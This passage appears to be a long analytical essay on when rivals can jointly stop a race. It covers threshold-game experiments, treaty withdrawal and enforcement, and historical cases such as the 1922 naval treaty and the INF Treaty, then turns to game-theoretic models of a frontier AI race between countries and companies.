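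When the threshold was known to be 150 chips, a student who expected the other nine to give 15 each did best to give 15 too, because those chips cost €6 and giving them avoided a loss of €15. It was also an equilibrium for nobody to give anything, so the group was in a kind of stag hunt.

When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowered the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That was worth €0.15 to the student who gave the chip. With the usual €0.05, the student's benefit was €0.20, but the chip cost €1. The students were in a prisoner's dilemma, because the same chip was worth €2 to the group as a whole.

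| What was uncertain | Average chips per group | Groups that avoided the loss | Students who gave less than they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151 | 8 of 10 | 2% |
| Size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 156 | 10 of 10 | 2% |
| Threshold (100 to 200) | 77 | 0 of 10 | 82% |
| Both | 80 | 0 of 10 | 75% |

Cooperation collapsed when students were uncertain about the point at which disaster would begin, even though they proposed higher totals than the others did. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did not harm cooperation. In each of the two groups that failed when both were known, one student had given much less than promised.

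Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then asked how much uncertainty it takes to make cooperation fail. A student who withholds one expensive chip saves €0.95, after subtracting the €0.05 lost by not giving it. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of *n* chips, withholding one raises the chance of disaster by 1/*n*, at an average cost of €15/*n*. If everyone else does their part, a student does better by giving the chip only when *n* is below about 15.8.

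| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the second row, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. The first and last rows match the 2012 results, so they probably come from the same sessions rather than a replication.

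Narrowing the range of possible thresholds from 100 chips to 20 made students more honest but did not save any group. Research into where a danger begins may therefore do little to help cooperation until its estimates are quite precise. Barrett and Dannenberg warn that early signs of a tipping point may be wrong or come too late.

These students had no inspectors or penalties, so the results don't show that an agreement with both would fail, but they do suggest that it would need stronger penalties. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that "nature herself enforces an agreement" when the threshold is known. If it is unknown, the parties have to enforce the agreement themselves, for example by restricting trade with those who don't take part. They can also agree on a visible limit well short of the suspected danger. But crossing that limit slightly would probably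 cause no disaster, so each party would be relying on the others to punish a violation that hadn't yet harmed anyone.

### The right to leave

Many treaties allow a member to withdraw lawfully without the others' consent, often just by giving notice. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, finds such clauses in agreements on trade, human rights, the environment and arms control.

A right to leave makes an agreement easier to join. Suppose a party gains 3 from a joint stop, but there is a 10% chance that a new threat will make it lose 50 instead. If it could never leave, joining would be worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 50 = −2.3 on average, so it would refuse. If it can leave when the threat appears, joining is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. But if there is no penalty for leaving, the others know that it can also leave whenever racing looks slightly better.

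An exit fee can solve part of the problem. With a fee of 10, joining is still worth 1.7, and the party would not leave for a gain of 2. In a 2001 article on trade agreements, Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner similarly argue that escape clauses, which let a country temporarily suspend its obligations, make agreements easier to reach and more durable if using them has a cost agreed in advance.

In a race, the others also need time to respond to a withdrawal. If the departing party keeps to the limits and admits inspectors until its notice expires, and the others can prepare in the meantime, they are safe as long as

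notice period + breakout time > response time.

Suppose a party needs 24 months to break out without preparation, and the others need six months to respond. The others would then be safe even without notice. But a party that has prepared its designs and stockpiled parts within the rules might break out in only two months, so the others would need more than four months' notice. The three months required by the Non-Proliferation Treaty would be too short. The parties should therefore base the notice period on the shortest breakout time the rules allow, and continue inspections until the notice expires.

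A party can also withdraw to avoid penalties. Helfer notes that Germany, Italy and Japan left the League of Nations in the decade before the Second World War and so avoided even its mild sanctions. A state that leaves a treaty remains responsible for earlier violations, but someone still has to enforce that responsibility. If the parties have posted bonds, they could agree not to return a departing party's bond until the others have had time to respond.

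A treaty can require a good reason for leaving, but the departing state usually decides whether its own reason is good enough. The legal scholar Schwelb, quoted in *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties*, accepts this but insists that the state decide in good faith. The other parties therefore have to trust it not to invent an emergency.

Helfer also sees some good in exit clauses, because a state that announces its departure and submits to scrutiny shows more respect for the rules than one that stays and cheats in secret. A public withdrawal at least spares the other parties the delay in detecting secret cheating.

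### Newcomers who never signed

An agreement can include every party in the race and still fail when a new party enters. The newcomer has posted no bond and admits no inspectors. It may also catch up more easily if the signatories have stopped. This differs from ordinary free riding because the signatories can't set their participation threshold to include a party that doesn't exist yet.

A cap protects the signatories against a newcomer better than a complete ban does. If a newcomer can build 20 missiles a year, it needs five years to match signatories that keep 100 each, but its first missile puts it ahead of signatories that have none. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that an agreement allowing a state a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring for cheating than one allowing none, because a few hidden weapons matter less. However, a cap leaves in place some of the danger the signatories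 wanted to remove.

Signatories can also use trade restrictions to make staying outside costly, as the Montreal Protocol did. Such restrictions are less likely to work against a newcomer that expects to gain a decisive advantage.

Newcomers may have reason to distrust the agreement itself. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the United States and the Soviet Union used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. A newcomer asked to stop far behind the others is in the laggard's position and may want compensation. The signatories may want a right to resume racing if a newcomer gets too close, but then they have to trust one another not to exaggerate the threat.

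### Parties divided within themselves

A government that promises to stop may be unable to make all of its own people stop. Suppose it orders 20 laboratories to end their work, and each independently has a 1% chance of disobeying in any year. The chance that at least one disobeys is then about 18% a year. If a single violation ended the agreement, an agreement between two such governments would last about three years on average, even if neither wanted to cheat.

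The agreement could instead give a government a short time to close a laboratory that disobeyed it and report what it did. But a government that planned to cheat could blame a laboratory it had secretly encouraged, as the Soviet Union might have done with its hidden biological weapons programme. A moderate fine for every violation, whoever ordered it, avoids having to judge intentions and gives the government a reason to police its staff.

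Inspections can help a government control its own agencies. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders reconsidered inspections in the 1980s and concluded that the military was resisting them more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. A rival may therefore learn little about what a government wants from an agency's objections to inspectors.

Powell describes how a struggle over who governs a country can lead to international conflict. When power shifts between factions that can't commit to how they will share power or wealth, states can end up fighting even though they wouldn't if each were a single decision-maker. A domestic law can make it harder for the next faction in office to abandon an agreement, but Helfer (2019), in *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict*, treats it as unresolved whether a treaty's obligations end in domestic law when the state withdraws.

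A government may also be divided over whether to penalise a violation, because the officials who negotiated the agreement may not want to admit that it has failed. NIPP (2026), an American institute sceptical of arms control, claims that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. This is a critic's account, but better inspections wouldn't fix the reluctance it describes. A government could give the decision to an office that had no part in the negotiations, or set the response to each kind of violation in advance. Its political leaders would still have to carry out the response, when they might prefer to believe the other side's excuse.

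## When have rivals left a race together?

Despite these difficulties, rival states and firms have sometimes stopped racing at the same time. Six cases since the First World War differ in whether the parties could inspect each other, whether an outsider could compel them to stop, and how much each had to give up.

### Battleships, 1922

After the First World War, the United States and Japan continued the large naval programmes they had begun during the war, and Britain had to try to match them. The historian Tadashi Nakatani writes in 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021) that the race significantly burdened all three countries' finances. The United States had already spent about $330 million on 15 unfinished *capital ships*, the battleships and battlecruisers at the centre of the race.

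Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, gave the opening speech at a conference in Washington in November 1921, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921). He argued that if one power kept building, the others would build ships to rival it, and that nobody should expect any power to stop alone. His argument fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, because he left open whether a power would still build if the others stopped. The American and Japanese navies each saw the other as its most likely enemy, so their admirals may well have preferred a lead to a joint stop. Britain had good reason to want a joint stop, since it could only come third if the race went on.

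Hughes proposed that the three powers scrap or cancel 66 capital ships, build none for ten years, and fix their tonnage in the ratio 10:10:6, with Japan getting the 6. The Japanese navy calculated that it needed 70% of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific. The American navy had calculated much the same, so it wanted to hold Japan to 60%.

Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, overruled his officers and accepted 60%. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to add to their fortifications on many Pacific islands, which made the smaller Japanese fleet safer near home. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a website on naval history, Japan also kept the new battleship *Mutsu*, which schoolchildren had helped pay for. To balance it, the United States completed two more ships and Britain was allowed to build two.

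The final treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. A ship due for immediate scrapping had to be made unfit for combat within six months and destroyed within 18. Each power had to tell the others when it began and finished a replacement ship, and how large the ship was, but the treaty gave nobody a right of inspection.

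The race in battleships stopped, and in London in 1930 the powers agreed not to begin any replacements before the end of 1936. But the Washington treaty had limited only the size of cruisers (10,000 tons, with 8-inch guns), not their number, so the navies competed in building cruisers instead until the London treaty limited those too.

The powers also cheated on ship size, which is harder to see from a distance than the number of ships. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, report that a Japanese cruiser and an Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20%. Two American aircraft carriers displaced nearly 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000. The historian Robert Kaufman, whom they cite, argues that the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and that domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to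 those it knew about or suspected.

Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty expired two years later, as its terms allowed. Japanese delegates walked out of new talks in January 1936. The *Los Angeles Times*, quoted by the U.S. Naval Institute, wrote "So now for a naval race!", and American and British leaders were confident of winning any race that followed.

### Cigarette commercials, 1971

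In the 1960s, American cigarette companies competed through commercials on television and radio. The commercials cost money, and from 1968 they also led to anti-smoking advertisements, because broadcasters had to carry one for every four cigarette advertisements, according to *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking*.

*The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) finds that advertising had no significant effect on total demand for cigarettes but did stimulate competition between the companies before the ban. If so, the commercials mainly won customers from rivals, as in a prisoner's dilemma. A company that stopped its commercials on its own would have lost customers, and most of the anti-smoking advertisements would have continued because its rivals were still advertising. An agreement to stop together might have broken antitrust law.

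The cigarette companies did not have to promise anything, because Congress banned the commercials. President Nixon signed the law in April 1970. EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban* reports that the Senate postponed the ban until 2 January 1971 so that the companies could advertise during the New Year's Day football games. The ban bound every company with or without its consent, so it was an imposed rule rather than a joint exit. It is still a useful comparison because it shows what rivals do when an outsider removes the risk of stopping alone.

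Anyone with a television could spot a violation. The companies stopped advertising on air but moved their spending into print. Congress had expected something like this. According to the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, a clause in the Senate's bill let the Federal Trade Commission, a regulator, act early if the shift became a "gross abuse".

The political scientist Doron, writing in 1979, calls the ban "one of the neater examples of industry's using regulation for its own purposes". He points out that cigarette consumption had been falling before 1971 and then began to rise. Once the cigarette commercials were gone, broadcasters no longer had to balance them with anti-smoking advertisements, so those disappeared too. Their loss may explain part of the rise, though smoking could have increased for other reasons.

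The companies' savings depended on how much more they then spent on print, so they may have gained more from the end of the anti-smoking advertisements than from the end of their own. Investors had welcomed restrictions on cigarette advertising before. In the early 1950s, the companies advertised their brands as easier on the throat than others. According to an article in the magazine Regulation (1986), this constantly reminded smokers of what smoking did to them. The companies' share prices recovered when such advertising stopped and the Federal Trade Commission prohibited it, although large companies benefited more than small ones.

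### Nuclear tests, 1958–61

By 1961 the nuclear powers had exploded about 200 bombs, most of them in the atmosphere, where the fallout spread across borders. According to Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* (2011), the weapons establishments pushed hard to keep testing. For them the race was probably a prisoner's dilemma, since a country that tested alone could improve its bombs while its rival's stayed the same. Political leaders also had to answer for the fallout, so they may have faced something closer to a stag hunt.

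On 31 March 1958, days after finishing its largest series of nuclear tests yet, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and called on the other powers to do the same. The United States was about to begin its own series. The announcement put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, an American research institute that publishes declassified documents. In August, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year once negotiations on a permanent ban began. The Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn, and Moscow radio claimed that others had forced the country to do so. Both sides stopped testing in November.

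They had exchanged declarations but signed nothing, so either could start testing again without breaking a treaty. They had no inspectors either, and each relied on its own instruments. These could pick up a large explosion in the atmosphere, but the two sides disagreed about how to detect smaller underground tests. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the Soviet government feared inspections could expose how far it had exaggerated the number of nuclear weapons it could deliver, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

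The moratorium lasted just under three years. On 1 September 1961, shortly after work on the Berlin Wall began, the Soviet Union started an extensive series of tests, one with an estimated yield of fifty megatons. Four days later President Kennedy ordered American underground tests to resume. Khrushchev blamed Western threats of war over Germany. Time's *Nikita Khrushchev* (1961) reported that week that he had promised for months not to test first.

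He had probably been preparing to test while he made those promises. In 1958 Time magazine estimated that the United States needed 18 months to prepare a full-scale test, and Soviet engineers are unlikely to have been much faster. Instruments that detect explosions can't detect preparations, so the United States had almost no warning. In 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they were easiest to detect, but they went on testing underground.

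### Argentina and Brazil, 1991

Argentina and Brazil were rivals, and each had a nuclear programme that could have produced a bomb. Brazil had prepared what looked like a test site in the Amazon. In September 1990 President Fernando Collor went there and threw a spadeful of lime into the shaft to show that the project was over.

This race was probably a stag hunt, or became one. Military and elected governments alike kept moving towards an agreement, which is hard to explain if either country was determined to get ahead. Physics Today's *ABACC to the Future* traces the process back to 1980, when the two military presidents signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation and their experts began to meet. In 1985, elected presidents jointly declared that both programmes were peaceful. The countries agreed on a common system for accounting for nuclear material in 1990, and in July 1991 on a treaty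 that forbade both to test, use or make nuclear weapons.

Argentina and Brazil at first planned to have their nuclear commissions inspect each other's country directly, a participant recalls in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session*. Instead they set up a joint agency, ABACC, and in December 1991 signed a further agreement that brought in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. ABACC carried out 186 inspections in 1994 and 159 in 1996.

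Nuclear Engineering International argues that rivals have an advantage as inspectors because each naturally wants to stop its neighbour getting a bomb. Inspectors from a rival may also be easier to accept, because each country gets as much access as it gives. But the article also reports that neither country intended to sign the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which would have given international inspectors wider access.

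Neither country has built a bomb. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has said that ABACC helped end a potentially disastrous arms race. Its role was probably smaller than that, since relations had been improving for a decade before the first inspection. The inspections may have done more to keep later governments from restarting the race than to end it.

### Biological weapons, 1972

The United States was spending $300 million a year on biological weapons when President Nixon unconditionally ended the programme in 1969, three years before there was a treaty. The American government evidently preferred to stop whatever the Soviet Union did. The Soviet government turned out to prefer continuing, even after the United States had stopped, and would have continued if it hadn't. The race was therefore neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt, and only the Soviet Union needed an agreement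 to restrain it.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Britain's original draft would also have banned research and provided for on-site verification. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text, according to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland.

At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own biological weapons programme. Milton Leitenberg, who co-wrote a history of the programme, testified that its main organisations had between 40 and 50 facilities for research, development and production, some of them under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian body (U.S. House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, 2014).

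Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that American disinformation did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. The disinformation could have encouraged Soviet leaders to believe that the Americans were cheating too, in which case fear might have explained the violation. Leitenberg's sources had some reason to play down their mistakes, but they had at least as much reason to blame the Americans.

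The outside world learned about the programme mostly from defectors. In 1979 an accident at Sverdlovsk killed at least 64 people, and the Soviet government hid its cause. In May 1990 the United States and Britain formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty. According to CISSM (2013), when Colonel Kanatjan Alibekov of Biopreparat brought a draft denial to the deputy foreign minister, Victor Karpov, Karpov told him he knew that "none of what is written here is true".

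President Boris Yeltsin told Western leaders about the programme in 1992 and banned further work. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* notes that Western officials have still expressed doubts about Russia's compliance. Russia denies any illegal work. The doubts are hard to settle because laboratories that make medicines can also serve a weapons programme.

### Intermediate-range missiles, 1987

In 1979 NATO decided to deploy new American missiles in Western Europe in response to Soviet ones, while offering to negotiate limits on both. If its members meant the offer, they were behaving like stag hunters. By then the race had produced thousands of missiles that could reach their targets in minutes.

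The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Although the ban applied equally to both countries, the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 missiles by the 1991 deadline and the United States 846, according to NATO, because the Soviet Union had more to begin with.

The treaty let each side check the other by satellite and through five types of on-site inspection, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The inspections stopped ten years after the last missiles were gone, but the ban had no end date.

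From at least 2013, the United States complained that Russia was violating the treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile. Russia denied this and made accusations of its own. The United States suspended its participation and gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty lapsed six months later. The Trump administration also wanted to leave because China, which had never signed the treaty, was building up its forces in the Pacific and could deploy missiles that the treaty barred the United States from deploying.

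### Inspection, enforcement and symmetry

| Case | Could the parties inspect? | Could an outsider compel them? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | No, but the ships were hard to hide | No | In force for 13 years, with cheating on size |
| Cigarette commercials | No need, since anyone could watch | Yes | Companies complied and moved to print |
| Nuclear tests | No, only detect explosions from a distance | No | Ended openly after less than three years |
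| Argentina and Brazil | Yes | No, though the IAEA inspects too | No bomb in either country |
| Biological weapons | No | No | One party cheated from the start |
| Intermediate-range missiles | Yes, until 2001 | No | In force for 31 years |

Two agreements between states went decades without known large-scale cheating, longer than any others, and both had inspectors. The agreement with the most serious cheating had no inspectors and covered something easy to hide. The theory of verification predicts this pattern. Among the agreements without inspectors, states complied best on things outsiders could see, such as the number of battleships and whether a bomb had gone off.

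Verification did little to stop a party from leaving openly, though. Japan gave its two years' notice, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in full view. In both cases the other side had no way to make staying worthwhile. Finding a violation did not lead to a remedy either. The United States complained about the Russian missile for about six years without getting it removed, then left the INF Treaty.

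Of these rivals, only the cigarette companies faced an outsider who could compel them, and theirs is the only stop that no party could end. They still competed, but moved their advertising to print, much as the navies moved to building cruisers and the nuclear powers moved their tests underground. The INF Treaty likewise left out missiles launched from aircraft and ships. A joint stop covers only what the agreement names, and the parties still have reasons to compete in everything else.

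Symmetry is harder to judge because the parties can be equal in several ways. Argentina and Brazil had similar programmes and accepted identical inspections, and their agreement has lasted. Japan accepted a lower limit than its rivals, and by 1930 the naval officers who resented the ratio were challenging the treaty. The INF Treaty required one side to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the other, but it still worked. Equal rules didn't help the Biological Weapons Convention, because one party wanted the weapons and the other did not. Similar aims therefore seem to matter more than similar sacrifices.

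We can't conclude much from these cases. With six cases and at least three explanations, almost any pattern could be a coincidence. Argentina and Brazil had inspectors, similar programmes and improving relations all at once, so we can't tell from their success which of these mattered. The set is also a list of treaties, so it leaves out races that nobody managed to stop. In his 1921 speech, Hughes described two peace conferences at The Hague, in 1899 and 1907, that were supposed to limit armaments but produced only resolutions. Germany refused to discuss the subject at the second.

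### Did they stop only where stopping was cheap?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raise a more specific form of this objection. They were answering scholars they call the *managerial school*, including the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had found that states usually keep their treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violators. These scholars concluded that violations mostly come from unclear wording, lack of capacity or unexpected changes, and that states should treat them as problems to solve together.

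Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but not the conclusion drawn from it. They compare that reasoning to that of a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. She counts the mistakes at its concerts, finds about as many as in a rival district that made no cuts, and decides that rehearsals don't matter. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose what to attempt, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to see broken.

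The important measure of a treaty is therefore its *depth of cooperation*, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In a prisoner's dilemma, deeper agreements need stronger punishments. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two states that would each set a tariff of 100% without a treaty. In their example, an agreement to cut tariffs by 5% holds if cheating leads to two periods of punishment, but no agreement to cut them by more than about 37% can hold, even if the punishment lasts forever.

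Many arms control agreements have been shallow. The first strategic arms limitation agreement, in 1972, froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had begun. The second would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%. Downs and colleagues make a similar argument about the Montreal Protocol, since most of the emissions cuts came before states ratified it.

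All six cases look somewhat cheaper in this light.

- Congress had voted overwhelmingly for naval cuts before the Washington conference, and The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes how this forced President Harding to call it. He might never have got the money to finish his ships.
- The cigarette companies could still advertise in print, and they no longer had to face the anti-smoking advertisements.
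- The Soviet Union announced its halt to testing just after a large series, when it would have needed time to prepare the next one anyway.
- Argentina and Brazil gave up bombs that neither had built.
- Nixon had already ended the American biological programme, so the treaty cost the United States nothing. The Soviet Union would have had to give up a great deal, and it cheated.
- The missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty made up little more than 4% of the two countries' nuclear arsenals in 1987, according to an AFP report on SpaceWar.

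The pattern is not perfect. Hughes offered up ships that were already under construction. The money spent on them was gone, but the finished ships would have been worth something to the navy. Downs and colleagues call the Washington treaty the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made. They add that it had the most compliance problems, which is what their argument predicts for a deep agreement with weak enforcement.

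The INF Treaty is more awkward for them. It abolished a whole class of missiles without any formal penalties, and both sides kept to it for many years. They reply that it may be less deep than it looks, because the Soviet system, whose behaviour is the basis for comparison, soon ceased to exist. That is a fair point about the years after 1991, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1987 and destroyed its missiles before it collapsed. If a change of aims can explain away every deep agreement that lasts without enforcement, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the objection.

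The Chayeses, who are among the managerial scholars, argue that openness can deter cheating without sanctions, because a state that expects others to find out has less to gain from cheating. This is right when the gain depends on secrecy, as it did for Fudenberg and Koh's firms, but openness helps less when a state is willing to cheat in public. The Chayeses also warn that retaliation can set off further retaliation and do more harm than the original violation. Downs was still arguing with scholars who considered formal enforcement almost irrelevant in a later article, *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*.

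Both sides claim the same success, a set of rules against oil pollution from tankers. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged many times the legal amount. New rules in 1978 required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Owners complied almost perfectly, although the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. The managerial school credits the rule for making compliance easy to see. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could now also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its owner some $20,000 a day. Because both changes came at the same time, the case can't show which was more important.

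Another reply is that states may be in a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Downs and colleagues concede that their argument "fizzles" if prisoner's dilemmas and similar games are much rarer than game theorists assume. In the invented race with L = 45, a joint stop is worth 10 more to each party than racing, and neither party has a reason to cheat if it expects its rival to stop. Such an agreement would be deep and would hold without penalties. High compliance with little enforcement could therefore mean that states promised very little, or that they promised a lot in a stag hunt.

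## Could the developers of frontier AI stop together?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", where the frontier is the most capable AI built so far. He argued for coordination between the leading developers, government regulation, and international cooperation, above all between the United States and China. Hanania notes in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?* that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run rival companies, soon endorsed the essay. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #195* that Anthropic, Google and Altman's company OpenAI had all released new models by 19 November.

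Developers who call for a slowdown and keep going may be insincere. They may also be in a prisoner's dilemma, or in a stag hunt where nobody is confident enough in the others to stop. Their behaviour so far fits all three explanations, so the argument over which game they are in is mostly about what each party stands to gain and lose.

### Which game is it?

Most models of this race treat the United States and China as the two parties. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, models two countries that choose once, at the same time, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The model assumes that exactly one of them will develop *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks.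 Both countries gain from AGI, but the one that develops it may gain much more.

Despite the paper's title, the race it describes is not always a prisoner's dilemma. A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. If both countries choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, it always comes first. If either country accelerates, the AGI is riskier, which lowers each country's payoff by C.

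| C | T | R | P | S | Game | Critical belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 3 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma | – |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 | −3 | Stag hunt | 0.8 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | −2 | −6 | Stag hunt | 0.5 |
| 16 | −6 | 6 | −10 | −14 | Stag hunt | 0.25 |

Only when C is above 4, half the difference between coming first and coming second, would a country hold back if it were sure its rival would too. This fits the study's main result, that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived costs of acceleration exceed the advantage of being first, although the countries may still race.

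Stopping never becomes dominant in this example, however large C is. If the rival accelerates, the danger exists whether or not the country races too, so it might as well take its even chance of coming first. That would change if a second racer made a disaster more likely, as in the earlier invented race.

A second RAND paper, Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the alternative to cooperation is sabotage. Mutual cooperation gives both countries the most economic growth, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other. Root then adds decisive new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, since expecting to meet again often helps rivals cooperate. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds dangers that build up over time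 and threaten both countries. If he is right about sabotage, an agreement that only limited AI development would not address an important part of the conflict.

In both RAND papers, the outcome depends on how the shared danger compares with the advantage of winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute the size of that advantage. They trace the case for racing to four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, it would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else, a country's safety depends on who gets that power, and a rival is racing or soon will be. Under these assumptions, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, which they model with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0.

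They doubt that the winner could dominate the losers. If it couldn't, T would be lower and S higher, which would weaken both reasons to race. They also argue that T is lower than it looks because the winner would face several separate risks of catastrophe, including losing control of its own AI and preventive war, which Fearon and Powell describe as a danger when power shifts quickly.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified if the rival is certain to race. That is also true in a stag hunt. But they think such certainty is implausible and that a country's own choices affect what its rival does.

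There are better arguments for racing than fear of China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out and reply to three, each concerning a different part of the payoff table.

- AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so any delay has a cost. This lowers R. If the cost of delay is greater than the danger that stopping avoids, the race is a deadlock.
- Researchers may need more capable AI to learn how to make AI do what people intend (*alignment*). If so, a pause would do less to reduce the danger, and R would again be lower.
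- AI may speed up AI research so much that a small lead soon becomes a large one. This makes a lead more valuable and falling behind more costly.

A party that accepts the first argument has no reason to want better inspectors, because it would refuse even a perfectly enforced stop. Someone who wants a joint exit has to persuade that party the danger is greater than it thinks.

### How bad would losing control have to be?

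*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that can each pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at almost everything of economic value. It sets the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe victory is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs every state C, which can be much larger than 1. The other variables are the size of the lead, the winner's advantage over the loser, and how uncertain it is whether anyone can build superintelligence.

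A rough calculation shows how a state's choice depends on both C and the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the two states are equal, a state that races alone always wins unless there is a catastrophe, and the risk is the same whether one or both race. If the winner takes everything and the other state is going to pause, a state gets 0.5 on average by pausing too. If it races at a 15% risk, it gets 0.85 − 0.15C on average, so it prefers to pause if C is above about 2.3. The table gives this threshold for other estimates of the risk and for a prize that is divided less unequally.

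| Chance of catastrophe from racing | Winner takes everything | Loser still gets 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49 | 34 |
| 5% | 9 | 6 |
| 15% | 2.3 | 1.3 |

Someone who puts the risk at 15% need only think that a catastrophe would be a little worse than victory would be good. Someone who puts the risk at 1% needs to think the catastrophe would be about 50 times as bad as victory would be good. Two governments could therefore agree that losing control of superintelligence would be terrible and still be in different games because they disagree about how likely it is.

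The full model of Roussel and colleagues has four regions. Both states pause whatever the other does if C is high enough, and both race if it is low enough. In between, there can be a stag hunt, which they call "Trust", and a region in which the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Racing is most attractive when the states are nearly level. Uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause easier to sustain, because neither state can be confident that it would win by racing.

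They argue that the stag hunt is becoming more likely because more people now take the danger seriously. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause, and polls in which most Americans supported restrictions on superintelligence. This is weak evidence about the two governments' payoffs, because neither a letter nor a poll shows what a government would do if it were sure that its rival had stopped.

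Objections to a joint pause are often objections to a unilateral one. The American Enterprise Institute, which Roussel and colleagues quote, argued that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and pointed to a Chinese company's plans to invest over $53 billion in AI. That is an argument that S is bad, which supporters of a joint stop mostly accept. In the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, Scott Alexander imagines a supporter who keeps proposing that both countries pause and an opponent who keeps replying that China would race ahead. The supporter would rather discuss the harder questions of whether China might refuse to sign or might cheat.

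Treating each country as a single party also leaves out the companies. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their firms. But 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes a race in which a company that holds back for even a week may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. The company bears all of those losses but only a small part of the harm from a disaster. Companies can therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock while their governments are in a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms that care only about profits may prefer to race even if they see each other's progress immediately.

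### The race as an experiment

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play such a race for money. They recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company with one competitor. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

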